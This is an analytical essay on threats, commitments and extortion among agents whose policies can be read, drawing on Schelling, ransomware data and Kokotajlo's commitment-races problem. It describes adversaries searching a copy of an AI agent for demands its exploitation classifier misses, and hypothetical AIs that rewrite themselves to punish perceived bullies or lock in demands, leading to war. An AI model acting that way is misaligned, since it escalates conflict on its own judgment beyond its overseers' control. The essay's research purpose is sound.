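# Threats aimed at agents whose policies can be read, and the race to commit first

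## Threats, commitments and agents whose policies can be read

Bargaining theory studies how parties with partly conflicting interests settle what each of them gets. The economist Thomas Schelling shaped much of it in the 1950s, when he asked how someone could gain by threatening an act that would hurt both sides. Since at least 2009, writers on decision theory and artificial intelligence, many of them on internet forums, have studied a newer case, in which the parties are agents, such as computer programs, that can read one another's policies before they act. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation it may face. Anyone who has read an agent's policy knows how it would respond to a threat, and can decide on that basis whether to make one.

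### What counts as a threat

A threat is a commitment to harm another agent unless it meets a demand, where carrying out the harm also harms the threatener. If the harmful act would serve the speaker even without the demand, he is only giving a warning. A kidnapper who says he will kill a hostage if nobody pays the ransom is making a threat, because he has nothing to gain from the hostage's death. A lender who says he will repossess a house if the mortgage goes unpaid is giving a warning, though everyday speech might call it a threat, because selling the house recovers the loan. Schelling (1960) made the same distinction in *The Strategy of Conflict*, where telling a trespasser that one will call the police is a warning and telling him that one will shoot is a threat.

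A kidnapper who plans to take more hostages might gain something by killing this one, since the families of later hostages would believe his threats. But that gain comes entirely from the demands he will make of those families, so he still fails the test.

An offer to trade has the same conditional form as a threat ("if you do this, I will do that"), but the test separates these too. A travel agent who withholds a holiday from a customer who won't pay would have kept it anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion compares such a salesman with an armed robber by checking what happens to someone who refuses each of them against a baseline, meaning how things would normally have gone. The customer who declines the holiday is left where she started, while the passer-by who won't hand over her purse gets hurt and ends up worse off.

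In an example from the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Pressing a button would cost Alice $500 and destroy all of Bob's money. She demands $1,000 not to press it.

| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |
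| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice does not press | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Alice does best if Bob pays, which leaves him worse off than if she had never spoken. Both do worst if she presses the button. The forum post *Extortion and trade negotiations* uses these comparisons to define extortion, but most of the post is about how people disagree over the baseline outside toy examples. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the baseline to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviets took it to be a world in which countries may station missiles on their allies' soil, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. Each side could sincerely think the other had started the conflict. Two parties who both refuse to yield to threats can therefore still end up in conflict.

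Whether a proposal counts as a threat can depend on whether it is judged against a predictive baseline, what usually happens, or a moral one, how people ought to treat each other. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer by the predictive baseline but plainly a threat by the moral one. Nozick chose the moral baseline because the slave would prefer it. Asking whether the beating would happen without the demand gives the harsher answer, that the proposal is an offer. That answer is no guide to blame, but it is the useful one for questions about strategy, because refusal can only discourage harm that someone does for the sake of the demand. If the beatings come regardless, refusing the task does not make them stop.

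### Why anyone believes a threat

If Bob says no, Alice can either pay $500 to ruin him or keep the money, and ruining him gains her nothing. Bob can work this out as well as she can, so it is unclear why he should take her threat seriously.

Schelling's answer was that she has to give up the choice. "The power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself," Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining*, which became a chapter of the later book. His main illustration is a man who wants to buy a house for $16,000 when the seller knows that it is worth $20,000 to him. Saying that he won't pay more is useless because it is false, so he makes it true by signing an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $17,000 the house would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him, so he would rather walk away. The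 seller can see this and has to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

The size of the forfeit matters because, if it were $1,000, the buyer would still come out ahead at any price below $19,000, and the seller could hold out for nearly that much. The seller might also offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A commitment of this kind shifts the bargaining to the third party, and it holds only to the extent that he is hard to reach or has no reason to agree.

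Schelling treats a threat as a special sort of commitment, which fixes how one party will respond to what the other does. Once the target believes the threat, how much it would hurt the threatener to carry it out no longer affects the target's decision. This contradicts the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who held that a plausible threat must hurt its target more than it hurts the threatener. Schelling's counterexample is a man at breakfast who threatens to blow his brains out over your new suit unless you hand him the last slice of toast. If you know that he has left himself no choice, you hand over the toast, just as you would if he had threatened to throw his eggs at you.

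All this depends on the other side finding out in time. In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) says that a limit on one's own choices must be both observable and irreversible. He cites the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviets build a doomsday machine that no one can switch off but fail to tell the Americans about it.

The target of a threat can also bind himself. Schelling mentions traffic police who carry numbered tickets that no one can erase. An officer who writes down the licence number before he speaks to the driver can no longer let the driver off, so there is no point in threatening him. In Schelling's account, obstinacy protects people only if they show it before the threatener has bound himself. After that, it only ensures that both sides lose.

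### Chicken and the Ultimatum game

Two simple games come up often in this literature. In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The payoffs below are those Slantchev uses for a crisis between two states, where driving on stands for escalating. Driver A's payoff comes first.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives on** | 1, −1 | −5, −5 |

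A best response is the action that gives an agent the most, given what the others do. If B swerves, A's best response is to drive on (1 beats 0), and if B drives on, A's best response is to swerve (−1 beats −5). The two outcomes in which only one driver swerves are therefore stable, and the table gives no reason to expect one over the other. In a third stable outcome, both drivers choose at random, each driving on one time in five. Swerving and driving on then both give a driver −0.2 on average, so neither gains by changing, and they crash 4 percent of the time.

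If one side visibly destroys its own ability to back down, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it, the opponent's best response is to yield. The side that committed then gets 1 instead of an expected −0.2. Slantchev gives this move to only one player. If both players have it and use it before seeing the other do so, each gets −5. People use the term "commitment race" for the worry that agents will hurry into this outcome.

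In the Ultimatum game, a proposer offers the responder a share of, say, ten dollars. The responder can accept, or reject and leave both with nothing.

| Offer to the responder | If accepted (proposer, responder) | If rejected |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| $4 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |
| $1 | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

The best response to any offer above zero is to accept it. A proposer who knows that he faces a best responder offers $1. If the responder has visibly bound itself to reject anything under $5, the proposer's best offer becomes $5. (A later proposal has the responder accept low offers some of the time, just rarely enough that making them doesn't pay.)

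Turning down $1 resembles both carrying out a threat and refusing a trade. It costs the responder a dollar, as carrying out a threat would, but it leaves the proposer with no less than he had before the game, as a failed trade would. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion and ordinary haggling over gains from trade have the same payoff structure, and differ in the baseline and in the effects on third parties. People benefit from being known to be open to trade but are harmed by being known to be open to extortion.

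### What it means to read a policy

A policy is readable if another agent can learn it before acting. Governments and firms make their policies readable by publishing rules, as the United States does when it announces that it will not meet terrorists' ransom demands. Source code is more exact, since a reader can trace what the program does with any input. The weights of a neural network, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are usually too complex to understand by inspection, but anyone with a copy can run the network on invented situations and record what it does.

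A threatener who can read her target's policy can learn how he would respond to a demand without making it. If Alice asks Bob for $5,000 in a live negotiation, she reveals something about herself, she may provoke him, and he can answer with a bluff. If she has a copy of Bob's program, she can test demands of $1,000, $5,000 and $9,000 on it without Bob learning that anybody asked. She can also find out how he would react if she bound herself to carry out her threat, which is what she most needs to know before paying to do so. Bluffing fails when, as Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) puts it in *The Commitment Races problem*, others can observe an agent's thoughts, because they can see the bluff too.

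Readability also solves the problem that Schelling's house buyer had, because a program that will refuse to pay can show that it will refuse. So it isn't obvious whether readability favours the target or the threatener. *Factors of extortion scenarios* takes the extreme case of two agents with visible source code who can simulate each other perfectly, and finds two outcomes equally plausible. In one, the threatener foresees that the target will not give in and leaves it alone. In the other, the threatener has verifiably committed itself to carrying out the threat, so the target foresees that it will and pays.

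The same essay reports an argument that when only one side can predict the other, the worse predictor benefits, because only its commitments can be verified. This seems right only for an agent that already has a commitment worth verifying. If a readable agent simply makes its best response to whatever it meets, the other side learns only how much it will concede.

### Updateless agents and the order of learning

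Best responders can't make credible threats unless some outside device binds them, because carrying out the harm is never the best response once the target has refused. They also give in to any credible threat whose harm exceeds the demand. If Alice really will press the button, Bob pays, because paying leaves him with $9,000 and refusing leaves him with nothing.

An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned what it now knows. Even after Alice has threatened him, an updateless Bob asks which policy would have been best to have, counting the policy's effect on whether she threatens him at all.

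Whether Bob should refuse to pay depends on which kind of Alice he might meet. Suppose that with probability *q* she has bound herself to demand $1,000 whatever Bob's policy is, and that otherwise she reads his policy first and threatens him only if he would pay. If Bob's policy is to pay, both kinds threaten him and he ends with $9,000. If his policy is to refuse, the Alice who reads it leaves him alone and the other ruins him, so he ends with an average of $10,000 × (1 − *q*). Refusing is therefore better when *q* is below one in ten or, more generally, below the ratio of the demand to the harm. This makes refusal hardest to justify when the demand is small and the threatened harm is large.

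An updateless Bob whose policy was to refuse threats would still refuse after learning that he had met the Alice who never looked at his policy, and he would lose everything. Critics of updatelessness find this absurd. Its defenders reply that the same policy deterred every Alice who did look.

Kokotajlo describes going updateless as like making a bunch of commitments all at once, which raises the question of when an agent makes them relative to everyone else. A commitment can only sway someone who has learned of it, so committing first may not help. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter in a culture where a signed offer is absolutely binding. The seller signs for $19,000 on Monday, and the buyer signs for $16,000 on Tuesday, before the seller's letter arrives. Both are bound to their offers, so there is no sale.

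Kokotajlo likewise uses "first" and "later" for the order in which agents learn about each other, with a separate timeline for each agent. An agent yields to the commitments it knew about when it made its choice. Where agents can simulate one another, this order can differ from the order of events in time. A program that will not run until next year can influence a threatener today if the threatener has worked out what the program will do and has not yet committed itself.

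The risk of being threatened gives every agent whose policy can be read a reason to settle that policy before it looks at anyone else's. How much can someone who reads an agent's policy extract from it if it has not done so? And if agents protect themselves by committing early, without knowing each other's policies, does that solve the problem or just replace extortion with conflicts that no one can call off?

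## How an adversary who can read a policy chooses what to demand

An agent's concession threshold is the largest demand it will meet rather than suffer the threatened harm. An extortionist who can read the threshold demands exactly that amount, because a smaller demand would get her less and a larger one would get her nothing. How much she gains from reading the threshold, and whether her victims end up worse off, depend on what she would have demanded if she had to guess.

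### Guessing a threshold and reading it

Suppose Alice threatens a victim whose threshold is *t*, and demands *d*. If *d* is no more than *t*, the victim pays. If *d* is more than *t*, the victim refuses and Alice carries out the threat, as she committed in advance to do. This costs the victim 100 and Alice 20.

Say she can't read *t* and knows only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. Seven victims in ten will refuse a demand of 70, and in general a demand of *d* fails with probability *d*/100. Her expected gain is

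*d* × (1 − *d*/100) − 20 × *d*/100

which simplifies to 0.8*d* − *d*²/100 and is largest when *d* is 40. Six victims in ten then pay her 40, and the other four refuse and suffer the harm. On average she collects 24, spends 8 on carrying out threats, and keeps 16.

If she can read *t*, she demands exactly *t*. Every victim pays, so she never has to carry out her threat, and her average gain is 50.

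| | Alice guesses | Alice reads the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Her demand | 40 | *t* |
| Threats she carries out | 4 in 10 | none |
| Her average gain | 16 | 50 |
| Average victim's loss | 64 | 50 |
| Loss if the threshold is 70 | 40 | 70 |
| Loss if the threshold is 30 | 100 | 30 |
| Loss if the victim never concedes | 100 | 0 |

Reading policies makes both Alice and the average victim better off. When Alice has to guess, four in ten victims refuse, and each refusal destroys 120 between the two sides, so the average threat destroys 48. Reading prevents all of that loss, which leaves Alice better off by 34 and the average victim by 14.

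How Alice's ability to read policies affects a victim depends on the victim's threshold. A victim with a threshold of 30 would have refused the demand for 40 and lost 100, but now pays 30. One with a threshold of 70 would have paid 40, but now pays 70. Reading helps every victim whose threshold is under 40 and hurts every victim whose threshold is over 40. It most helps the victim that never concedes anything, which would lose 100 if Alice guessed. If she reads its policy before she commits herself, she sees that a threat would only cost her 20 and doesn't make one.

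So the best policy against a guesser is close to the worst against a reader. When Alice guesses, a victim does best with a threshold of at least 40, because paying 40 beats losing 100. When she reads, a victim loses exactly its threshold, so the ideal threshold is zero. If victims knew whether Alice was guessing or reading and could adjust their thresholds, these wouldn't stay evenly spread, and the averages in the table would change. The averages apply to victims whose thresholds depend on other things, such as habit, law or the cash they have in hand. An agent that makes its best response to each demand will pay anything short of 100, so Alice gets 40 from it if she guesses as above and almost 100 if she reads.

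The average victim's gain from Alice's reading also depends on her threatening everybody. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortionists would target whichever agent they judge most vulnerable. If Alice has time to threaten only one victim in ten, reading lets her pick the one with the highest threshold, which will be about 91 on average, or a loss of about 9 for each of the ten. If she picked one at random and guessed how much to demand, they would lose 6.4 each. Reading therefore makes the victims worse off as a group when Alice can choose whom to threaten.

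An adversary who has a copy of the victim's program can find the threshold *t* with little work. She tries a demand of 50 on the copy, then 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and after seven trials she knows *t* to within one unit.

Most real extortionists know something about a victim's threshold but not its exact value. Suppose Alice can tell only whether a threshold is above or below 50, perhaps from the victim's size. Her best demands are 50 from the high group, all of whom pay, and 15 from the low group, of whom three in ten refuse. She gains about 27 on average, and the average victim loses about 45, which is less than if she guessed or read thresholds perfectly. Victims in the low group mostly pay only 15, and those in the high group pay 50, when she could have taken 75 from them on average.

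Small errors in her reading barely matter. If it could be off by five in either direction, she demands five less than it shows, and again nobody refuses. In this model she does best to demand the bottom of the range she considers possible, as long as the top is no more than 20 above twice the bottom. Threats get carried out when she knows little and the victim might refuse all but the smallest demands.

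Reading can also make one of the usual defences useless. This is the counterthreat, a harm that the potential victim will inflict in return if Alice goes ahead. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice can press a button that costs her $500 and destroys $10,000 of Bob's money. According to the essay, if Bob is certain to respond by pressing a button that destroys $2,000 of her money and $1,000 of his, this is the same as a threat that costs Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000. Counterthreats work well against an Alice who has to guess thresholds. If one raised her cost of carrying out the threat from 20 to 60, she would demand only 20 and expect to gain 4. But an Alice who reads thresholds and has bound herself still gains 50, because nobody refuses and she never pays the cost. A counterthreat helps against her only if it lowers the victim's threshold or stops her from binding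 herself.

### Choosing the harm as well as the demand

The model assumes that Alice has committed to her threat, which is often the hardest part of making one, and that she has only one kind of harm to threaten. Neither assumption is needed if she can inflict harm in small amounts or run a small risk of a large harm.

Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, study an aggressor and a victim who can't commit to future actions. At every moment the victim chooses how fast to hand over money, and the aggressor chooses whether to start a war that would hurt both. If all-out war is her only option, the victim pays nothing, because he knows she would not start it. Schwarz and Sonin then let her take a visible action that leads to war only with some probability, which they compare to shooting over someone's head. With this option, she may get the victim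 to pay almost as much as the war would cost him.

This works because, if the aggressor lets a missed payment pass, the victim concludes that she always will and never pays again. So after a missed payment, the aggressor can either risk war, which will probably get the payments restarted, or do nothing and lose them for good. She prefers to risk war if the payments she can expect when war doesn't break out are worth at least as much as the loss she can expect if it does.

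Using the numbers above, suppose the victim would lose 100 in a war and Alice would lose 20, and the payments are worth 90 to her. If she commits an act with a one in ten chance of starting a war, she loses 2 on average and has a nine in ten chance of keeping the 90. She would prefer this to giving up the payments as long as the chance of war was below about 82 percent. She gains nothing from a certain war, because she loses 20 and has no one left to collect from. By ignoring a single act, the victim would lose only 10 on average, but Alice will repeat it for as long as he holds out, and war will eventually follow.

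Schwarz and Sonin illustrate this with the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain. When his superiors ordered him home, he demanded money and permission to stay. The court thought the demand ridiculous, because publishing the letters would have made him a traitor in both countries. He then published a pamphlet with a few scraps of the text and vague hints, any of which might have led the English to look for the rest. He got his allowance and was able to stay.

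The result holds only if the aggressor can always threaten again. If she can do harm only a fixed number of times, the victim pays nothing. Schwarz and Sonin also find many other stable outcomes in the same game, including one with no payments and one in which payments lapse every year until she gambles again. They show that extortion is possible without commitment, but don't predict how much of it to expect.

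Someone who can read the victim's policy can find out which of these outcomes she is in. She can check on a copy whether it would pay after a one in ten gamble, or after one in a hundred, and choose the mildest that works. She can also see how the threshold depends on the harm. If the victim pays up to half of what it expects to lose, doubling the harm doubles what she can demand. If its threshold is a fixed sum, a bigger harm gets her nothing more, so she has no reason to spend more on it. She can also exploit a policy that is less strict about small risks than large ones. Suppose the victim refuses demands backed by a certain loss of 100, but will pay 4 to remove a one in twenty chance of it, since that chance is an expected loss of 5. She can create that risk 25 times, charging 4 to remove it each time, and collect the 100.

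The last example works because the policy limits each demand but not the total, and nothing stops Alice from coming back. Schwarz and Sonin argue that, for the same reason, a steady stream of payments keeps the peace better than one large payment when no outsider can enforce a deal. An aggressor who has already received a lump sum has nothing left to lose by asking again. Some medieval cities paid their stronger neighbours every year.

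Ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a company's files and sell back the key, give some idea of how often extortionists return after being paid. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025), in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, studied 481 attacks on organisations, mostly Dutch. Of the 119 victims who paid, at least nine (7.6 percent) then faced a further demand. One gang accepted €10,000 and afterwards claimed that this had been the price per server, which brought the total to about €1.3 million. The victim, a company with no backups and revenue of at least €100 million, refused and spent between €2.5 million and €3.5 million on recovery. Meurs and colleagues think such cases are rare because gangs want future victims to trust them. An extortionist with one large target might have no future victims who would hear about a repeat demand, and so might lack this reason for restraint.

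### Searching for demands that a victim fails to recognise

Real policies are more complicated than a single threshold. Most agents want to refuse extortion and accept fair trades, so they need a way to tell them apart. In forum comments written after his post on commitment races, Kokotajlo considers an agent that maximises expected value but also has a classifier that judges whether a situation would amount to being exploited. The agent rules out any course of action it imagines that the classifier flags. Kokotajlo asks whether adversaries could find situations that ought to count as exploitation but that the classifier lets through. In machine learning, inputs tuned to make a classifier go wrong are called adversarial examples.

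A copy of the agent makes the search much easier. Suppose the classifier misses one disguised demand in a million. An extortionist who has to test her demands on the agent itself will almost certainly trigger the classifier and put the agent on guard. One who has a copy can try ten million versions on it, expect about ten to get through, and send the agent only one of those, so the agent never sees the failed attempts.

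An extortionist can disguise a threat in ordinary ways, as a protection racket does when it sells its victims insurance against damage it would otherwise do itself. Any test for exploitation also depends on a baseline, and an extortionist with a copy of the agent's policy can search for cases where the agent gets the baseline slightly wrong, then design her demand around one of them.

Kokotajlo suspects that this may not be a hard problem. If an adversary is much more intelligent than the agent, or can simulate it in detail and search by brute force, he thinks the agent would probably lose anyway, so its failure in those cases is weak evidence against the design. He also proposes a partial remedy, in which the classifier counts an offer as exploitation, whatever its terms, if someone appears to have simulated the agent to find terms it would wrongly accept. An adversary could then succeed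 only if the agent didn't know that she had a copy of it.

An agent can refuse offers from anyone who could have searched its policy for weak points, but if anybody can run its code, that includes every trading partner, and refusing them all means giving up most of its trade. If it refuses only offers that look like the product of a search, the adversary can limit her search to offers that look innocent. Refusal seems most useful where few others can get a copy of the code and the agent has a good idea of who they are.

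Kokotajlo also suggests letting the classifier change. The agent could revise the test through some process of moral and philosophical reasoning, much as courts reinterpret a constitution. It would still apply the current test to that reasoning, so that an adversary couldn't argue it into a weaker one. An old copy becomes less reliable if the classifier changes, but an adversary who has the whole program has the revising process too and can run it forward. Kokotajlo also worries that a test strict enough to catch every disguised demand may be wasteful, leading the agent to turn down good offers, even ordinary purchases, or act clumsily in other ways.

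### What ransomware gangs know about their victims

Ransomware gangs, like Alice, must decide what to demand from each company they break into, and some have obtained much of what she would want to read. The model fits them only loosely, because a gang loses almost nothing by withholding a key, whereas Alice loses 20 by carrying out her threat. Many gangs also steal data and threaten to publish it, so a victim can be paying both for the key and to prevent publication. Even so, older strains such as CryptoLocker charged every victim the same sum, as Alice would if she had to guess, while gangs that attack companies now mostly set a demand for each victim and then negotiate.

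*Ransomware Economics*, an earlier study of the same attacks by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, comes close to measuring the spread of thresholds. Its data cover 2019 to 2022 and combine reports to the Dutch police with the files of an incident response company, which businesses hire to deal with break-ins. Of 430 victims, 121 (28 percent) paid, half of them €35,000 or less. To estimate how many would pay any given sum, Meurs and colleagues assumed that victims who paid would have refused anything higher, which understates their thresholds, and that those who refused would have paid anything lower, which overstates them. Under these two assumptions, about 35 percent of victims would pay €100,000. Going by these figures, thresholds are low for most victims and very high for a few, and reading them should be most useful to an adversary when they are spread this way.

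The most a victim will pay rises with the harm it faces, and backups reduce that harm. Only 11 percent of victims who could fully restore their files paid, and they were still less likely to pay after the researchers allowed for other factors. Attackers look for backups and delete them, which increases the harm and so the amount a victim will pay.

Insurance ought to raise thresholds too, since someone else covers part of the ransom. Before any adjustment, 44 percent of insured victims paid, compared with 24 percent of uninsured ones, and the insured paid €708,105 on average against €133,016. But bigger companies with more to lose also buy more insurance, so Meurs and colleagues modeled the decision to pay and the amount paid as separate steps, and controlled for revenue, backups, data theft, the year and the source of the report. With these controls, insurance made no detectable difference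 to whether a victim paid, but insured victims who did pay paid about 2.7 times as much (2.8 in the abstract). Data theft followed the same pattern, with payments 4.4 times as large (5.5 in the abstract).

This is roughly what one would expect if gangs knew who was insured. If a gang asks every victim for the same sum, victims with higher thresholds accept more often but pay no more than the others. If it fits the demand to each victim's threshold, they pay more and accept about as often. But other explanations also fit the numbers. Insured victims may bargain less hard because the money isn't theirs. Insurance that covers lost revenue lets a company endure a longer shutdown, which could cancel out any extra willingness to pay. Companies that depend heavily on their computers may buy more insurance and have more to lose, in ways that revenue doesn't capture. Only 33 insured victims paid,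 and the data do not record whether the attackers knew they were insured.

In their later study, Meurs and colleagues analyzed the same incidents by stage of negotiation. Insured victims were again no more likely to pay, or to negotiate, but the attackers gave them smaller discounts. This also suggests that the gangs knew something about these victims, although it is not independent confirmation because it comes from the same incidents. Victims who had an incident response company were much more likely to negotiate and to get some discount, perhaps partly because companies that intend to pay are more likely to hire help.

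The same study includes 237 negotiation transcripts that ransomware groups had published or that had leaked. They show how a gang that can't read a victim's threshold can learn it by bargaining. In exchanges of up to ten messages, no victim got a discount or paid. In those with more than a hundred messages, 45 percent paid, and the median discount was 66 percent. By opening with a high demand and lowering it gradually, a gang can stop near the most that the victim will pay. LockBit 3.0 gave an average discount of only 8 percent, and 7 percent of its victims paid. Akira, Conti and REvil gave average discounts of between 22 and 41 percent, and about a third of their victims paid. These comparisons are rough, because the groups attacked different companies and because victims who never meant to pay tend to stop writing early.

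The ransomware gang HardBit appeared in October 2022 and released a second version of its software late that November. According to SecurityWeek, the ransom note for that version named no sum. The gang instead told victims to send it their insurance details anonymously. It argued, in a passage quoted by Tripwire, that the "sneaky insurance agent" bargains to avoid paying the claim and that only the insurer gains. As an example, it promised not to demand more than $10 million from a company insured for that amount. Security Affairs adds that insurance contracts forbid clients to tell the gangs how much cover they have.

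The offer makes more sense than it seems to. In the model, victims with low thresholds do better when Alice can read them, because she no longer asks for more than they will pay. An insured company also loses little by revealing a limit that somebody else will pay up to. The insurer bears the loss, which is a good reason for it to insist on secrecy. The gang, for its part, can't easily trust the answer, since a company with $10 million of cover has every reason to admit to one million. A document is better evidence. Tom Meurs, the lead author of both studies, told Computer Weekly that criminals often search a victim's network for its insurance policy so that they can set the demand accordingly. Once they have found it, a secrecy clause protects nobody. (The same article says that insured companies pay 2.7 times more often, but the figure in the study is for how much they pay.)

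The case of Angelo Martino is the closest on record to an extortionist who can read her victims. A US court sentenced him to 70 months in prison in July 2026. According to CyberScoop, he worked for a firm called DigitalMint, which assigned him to negotiate with the BlackCat ransomware group for five of its clients. The US Department of Justice says that from April 2023 he secretly gave the group those clients' insurance limits and negotiating positions. All five paid ransoms, totaling $75.3 million. Holt (2026), in *A ransomware negotiator who colluded with attackers to scam victims was sentenced*, reports individual ransoms of between $213,000 and $26.8 million.

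All five victims paid, in very different amounts, as we would expect if the extortionist knew each victim's threshold. In the Dutch data, fewer than three victims in ten paid. But five is a small number, prosecutors chose the case because it was serious, and companies that hire a negotiator are already more likely to pay. Jacobs, in *This ransomware negotiator was paid to fight hackers*, writes only that some of the payments were likely higher than they would otherwise have been. There is better evidence that the information was valuable, since BlackCat gave Martino a share of the ransoms in exchange for it.

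## The view that agents will race to commit before they read each other

If an extortionist reads a victim's policy before committing to a threat and sees that it never concedes, she gains nothing by threatening it, and the victim loses nothing. An agent that expects others to read its policy therefore has reason to settle it early, and the extortionist has reason to commit before she reads a refusal. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argues that these incentives can push agents to commit much sooner than is good for any of them.

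### Agents that bully and give way

The argument is about consequentialists in a narrow sense, meaning agents that consider only the expected consequences of their options and ignore how those options came about. When Alice threatens to press the button, a consequentialist Bob pays, just as a best responder does. Many people would want to refuse because she has no right to ask, but it makes no difference to him that she created the choice.

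Kokotajlo calls consequentialist agents both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to pay and unlikely to hit back, and they give in to credible threats unless they care enough about their reputation. In ordinary life they usually do. For example, a consequentialist child won't hand his lunch money to a bully if he thinks he will then lose it every day. Concern for reputation stops protecting these agents when a single encounter matters more than all the later ones.

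Meeting the same opponent repeatedly may not help either. The folk theorem, a family of results in game theory, shows that almost any division can be stable among players who keep meeting, provided each expects punishment for departing from it. Kokotajlo takes this to mean that whoever sets that expectation first gets to pick the division, though he offers this as an intuition and not a proof.

If two of these agents meet, the one that commits first controls the one that learns of the commitment. A potential victim can also win the race, by committing to refuse before the threatener commits to threaten. An agent that only wants to protect itself therefore has as much reason to hurry as one that wants to exploit others.

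"First" again refers to the order in which the agents learn about each other, not the order in which they act. Suppose Bob knows that Alice will commit to taking 90 of 100 units or else going to war, and she knows nothing about him. If Bob is a coward, he settles for 10, even though Alice hasn't yet bound herself. Alice knows of no demand from Bob that she could give in to.

Kokotajlo credits Wei Dai, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who all write about decision theory for AI, with describing the form the problem takes for updateless agents. Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, and no real agent can first work out everything that follows from what it knows. So somebody has to decide how long the agent should think, about game theory and about what other programs will do, before it becomes updateless. More thought makes the policy wiser, but also gives the agent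 time to discover other agents' commitments that it will feel it has to respect.

Dai later traced forum discussions of the problem back to 2009. He found most of them confused, but picked out a remark that an agent can't always win by thinking less than its opponents, because opponents who reason as it does will also decide to think less. He thought this might offer a way out of the race, but called it a "really hairy" basis for deciding how long to let an AI think.

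### Locking in unseen

In the simplest version of the race, two agents must divide 100 units. Each either commits to a demand *d* of more than 50 or waits. Neither sees the other's choice until both have chosen. An agent that waited then accepts whatever the other's demand leaves.

| | B waits | B locks in |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 100 − *d*, *d* |
| **A locks in** | *d*, 100 − *d* | 0, 0 |

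This is Chicken again, and as before nothing in the table tells two strangers which of them should give way. If they are alike and can't coordinate, the natural outcome to look at is the one in which both lock in with the same probability *p*. That is stable only if the two choices pay equally well:

*d* × (1 − *p*) = 50 × (1 − *p*) + (100 − *d*) × *p*

The left side is an agent's expected payoff from locking in, and the right side is its expected payoff from waiting. The solution is *p* = (*d* − 50)/50. Conflict occurs when both agents lock in, which happens with probability *p*².

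| Demand | Each locks in with probability | Conflict | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.2 | 4% | 48 |
| 75 | 0.5 | 25% | 37.5 |
| 90 | 0.8 | 64% | 18 |
| 99 | 0.98 | 96% | about 2 |

Two agents that could agree to wait would get 50 each. If they race instead, they lose very little with a demand of 60 but most of what they had to share with a demand of 90.

The table fixes the demand, but an agent free to choose would ask for more than 60. If both agents lock in more than half, locking in fails whatever the exact sums, so a bigger demand is no riskier than a smaller one. Against an opponent that locks in 60 with probability 0.2, a demand of 60 brings 48 on average and a demand of 90 brings 72. If waiting agents accept anything above zero, as consequentialists do, this pushes both agents towards the bottom row. They have a reason to ask for less only if a waiting agent might turn down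 a greedy demand.

In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, gave an example much like the first row. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may then lock in that demand before either learns that the other has done the same.

The chance that both AIs commit depends on how long verification takes and how much they hurry. Suppose verification takes a week, and each AI commits on a random day of the year unless it has already verified that the other has committed. Both then commit about 4 percent of the time. If the fear of coming second makes each choose a random day in the first two weeks instead, both commit 75 percent of the time.

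An obvious fix is for each AI to demand 60 percent unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this is enough. An AI may reason that others will challenge it if they can see that it would then withdraw its demand, so it is better off with a demand it can't withdraw.

### When both sides only want to be treated fairly

*The Commitment Races problem* gives an example that, unlike the lock-in game, doesn't need greedy agents. Two AIs think for a little while about game theory and commitment races, and then each rewrites itself to resist bullies and punish them heavily. Their definitions of bullying differ slightly. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into a war.

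Both solutions are standard answers to how two parties should divide the gains from a deal, and they often give the same division. They give different ones in the following case. Suppose A and B must share 100 units of computing power. A can use any amount, but B can use at most 50 units. Each usable unit is worth the same to whoever gets it, and without a deal both get nothing.

Nash's solution is the division with the largest product of the two gains. Here that is 50 each, since 50 × 50 is 2,500 and 60 × 40 is 2,400. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the gains in proportion to the most that each side could hope for, which is 100 for A and 50 for B. This gives A about 67 units and B about 33.

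If A has adopted Kalai-Smorodinsky and B has adopted Nash, A asks for 67 and B asks for 50. Each sees the other claiming 17 units too many, concludes that the other is a bully, and carries out the punishment. If the principles were swapped, A would ask for 50 and B for 33, leaving 17 units unclaimed. They fight only if each has adopted the principle that favours itself. A small bias in how each AI thinks about fairness would make this likely, even if neither noticed the bias.

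Kokotajlo thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on preventing such disasters, though he doesn't claim they are the default outcome. He suggests that an AI with good values could do worse than a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of a powerful AI with a worthless goal, if it gets into wars with every other value system it meets.

### What economists assume about backing down

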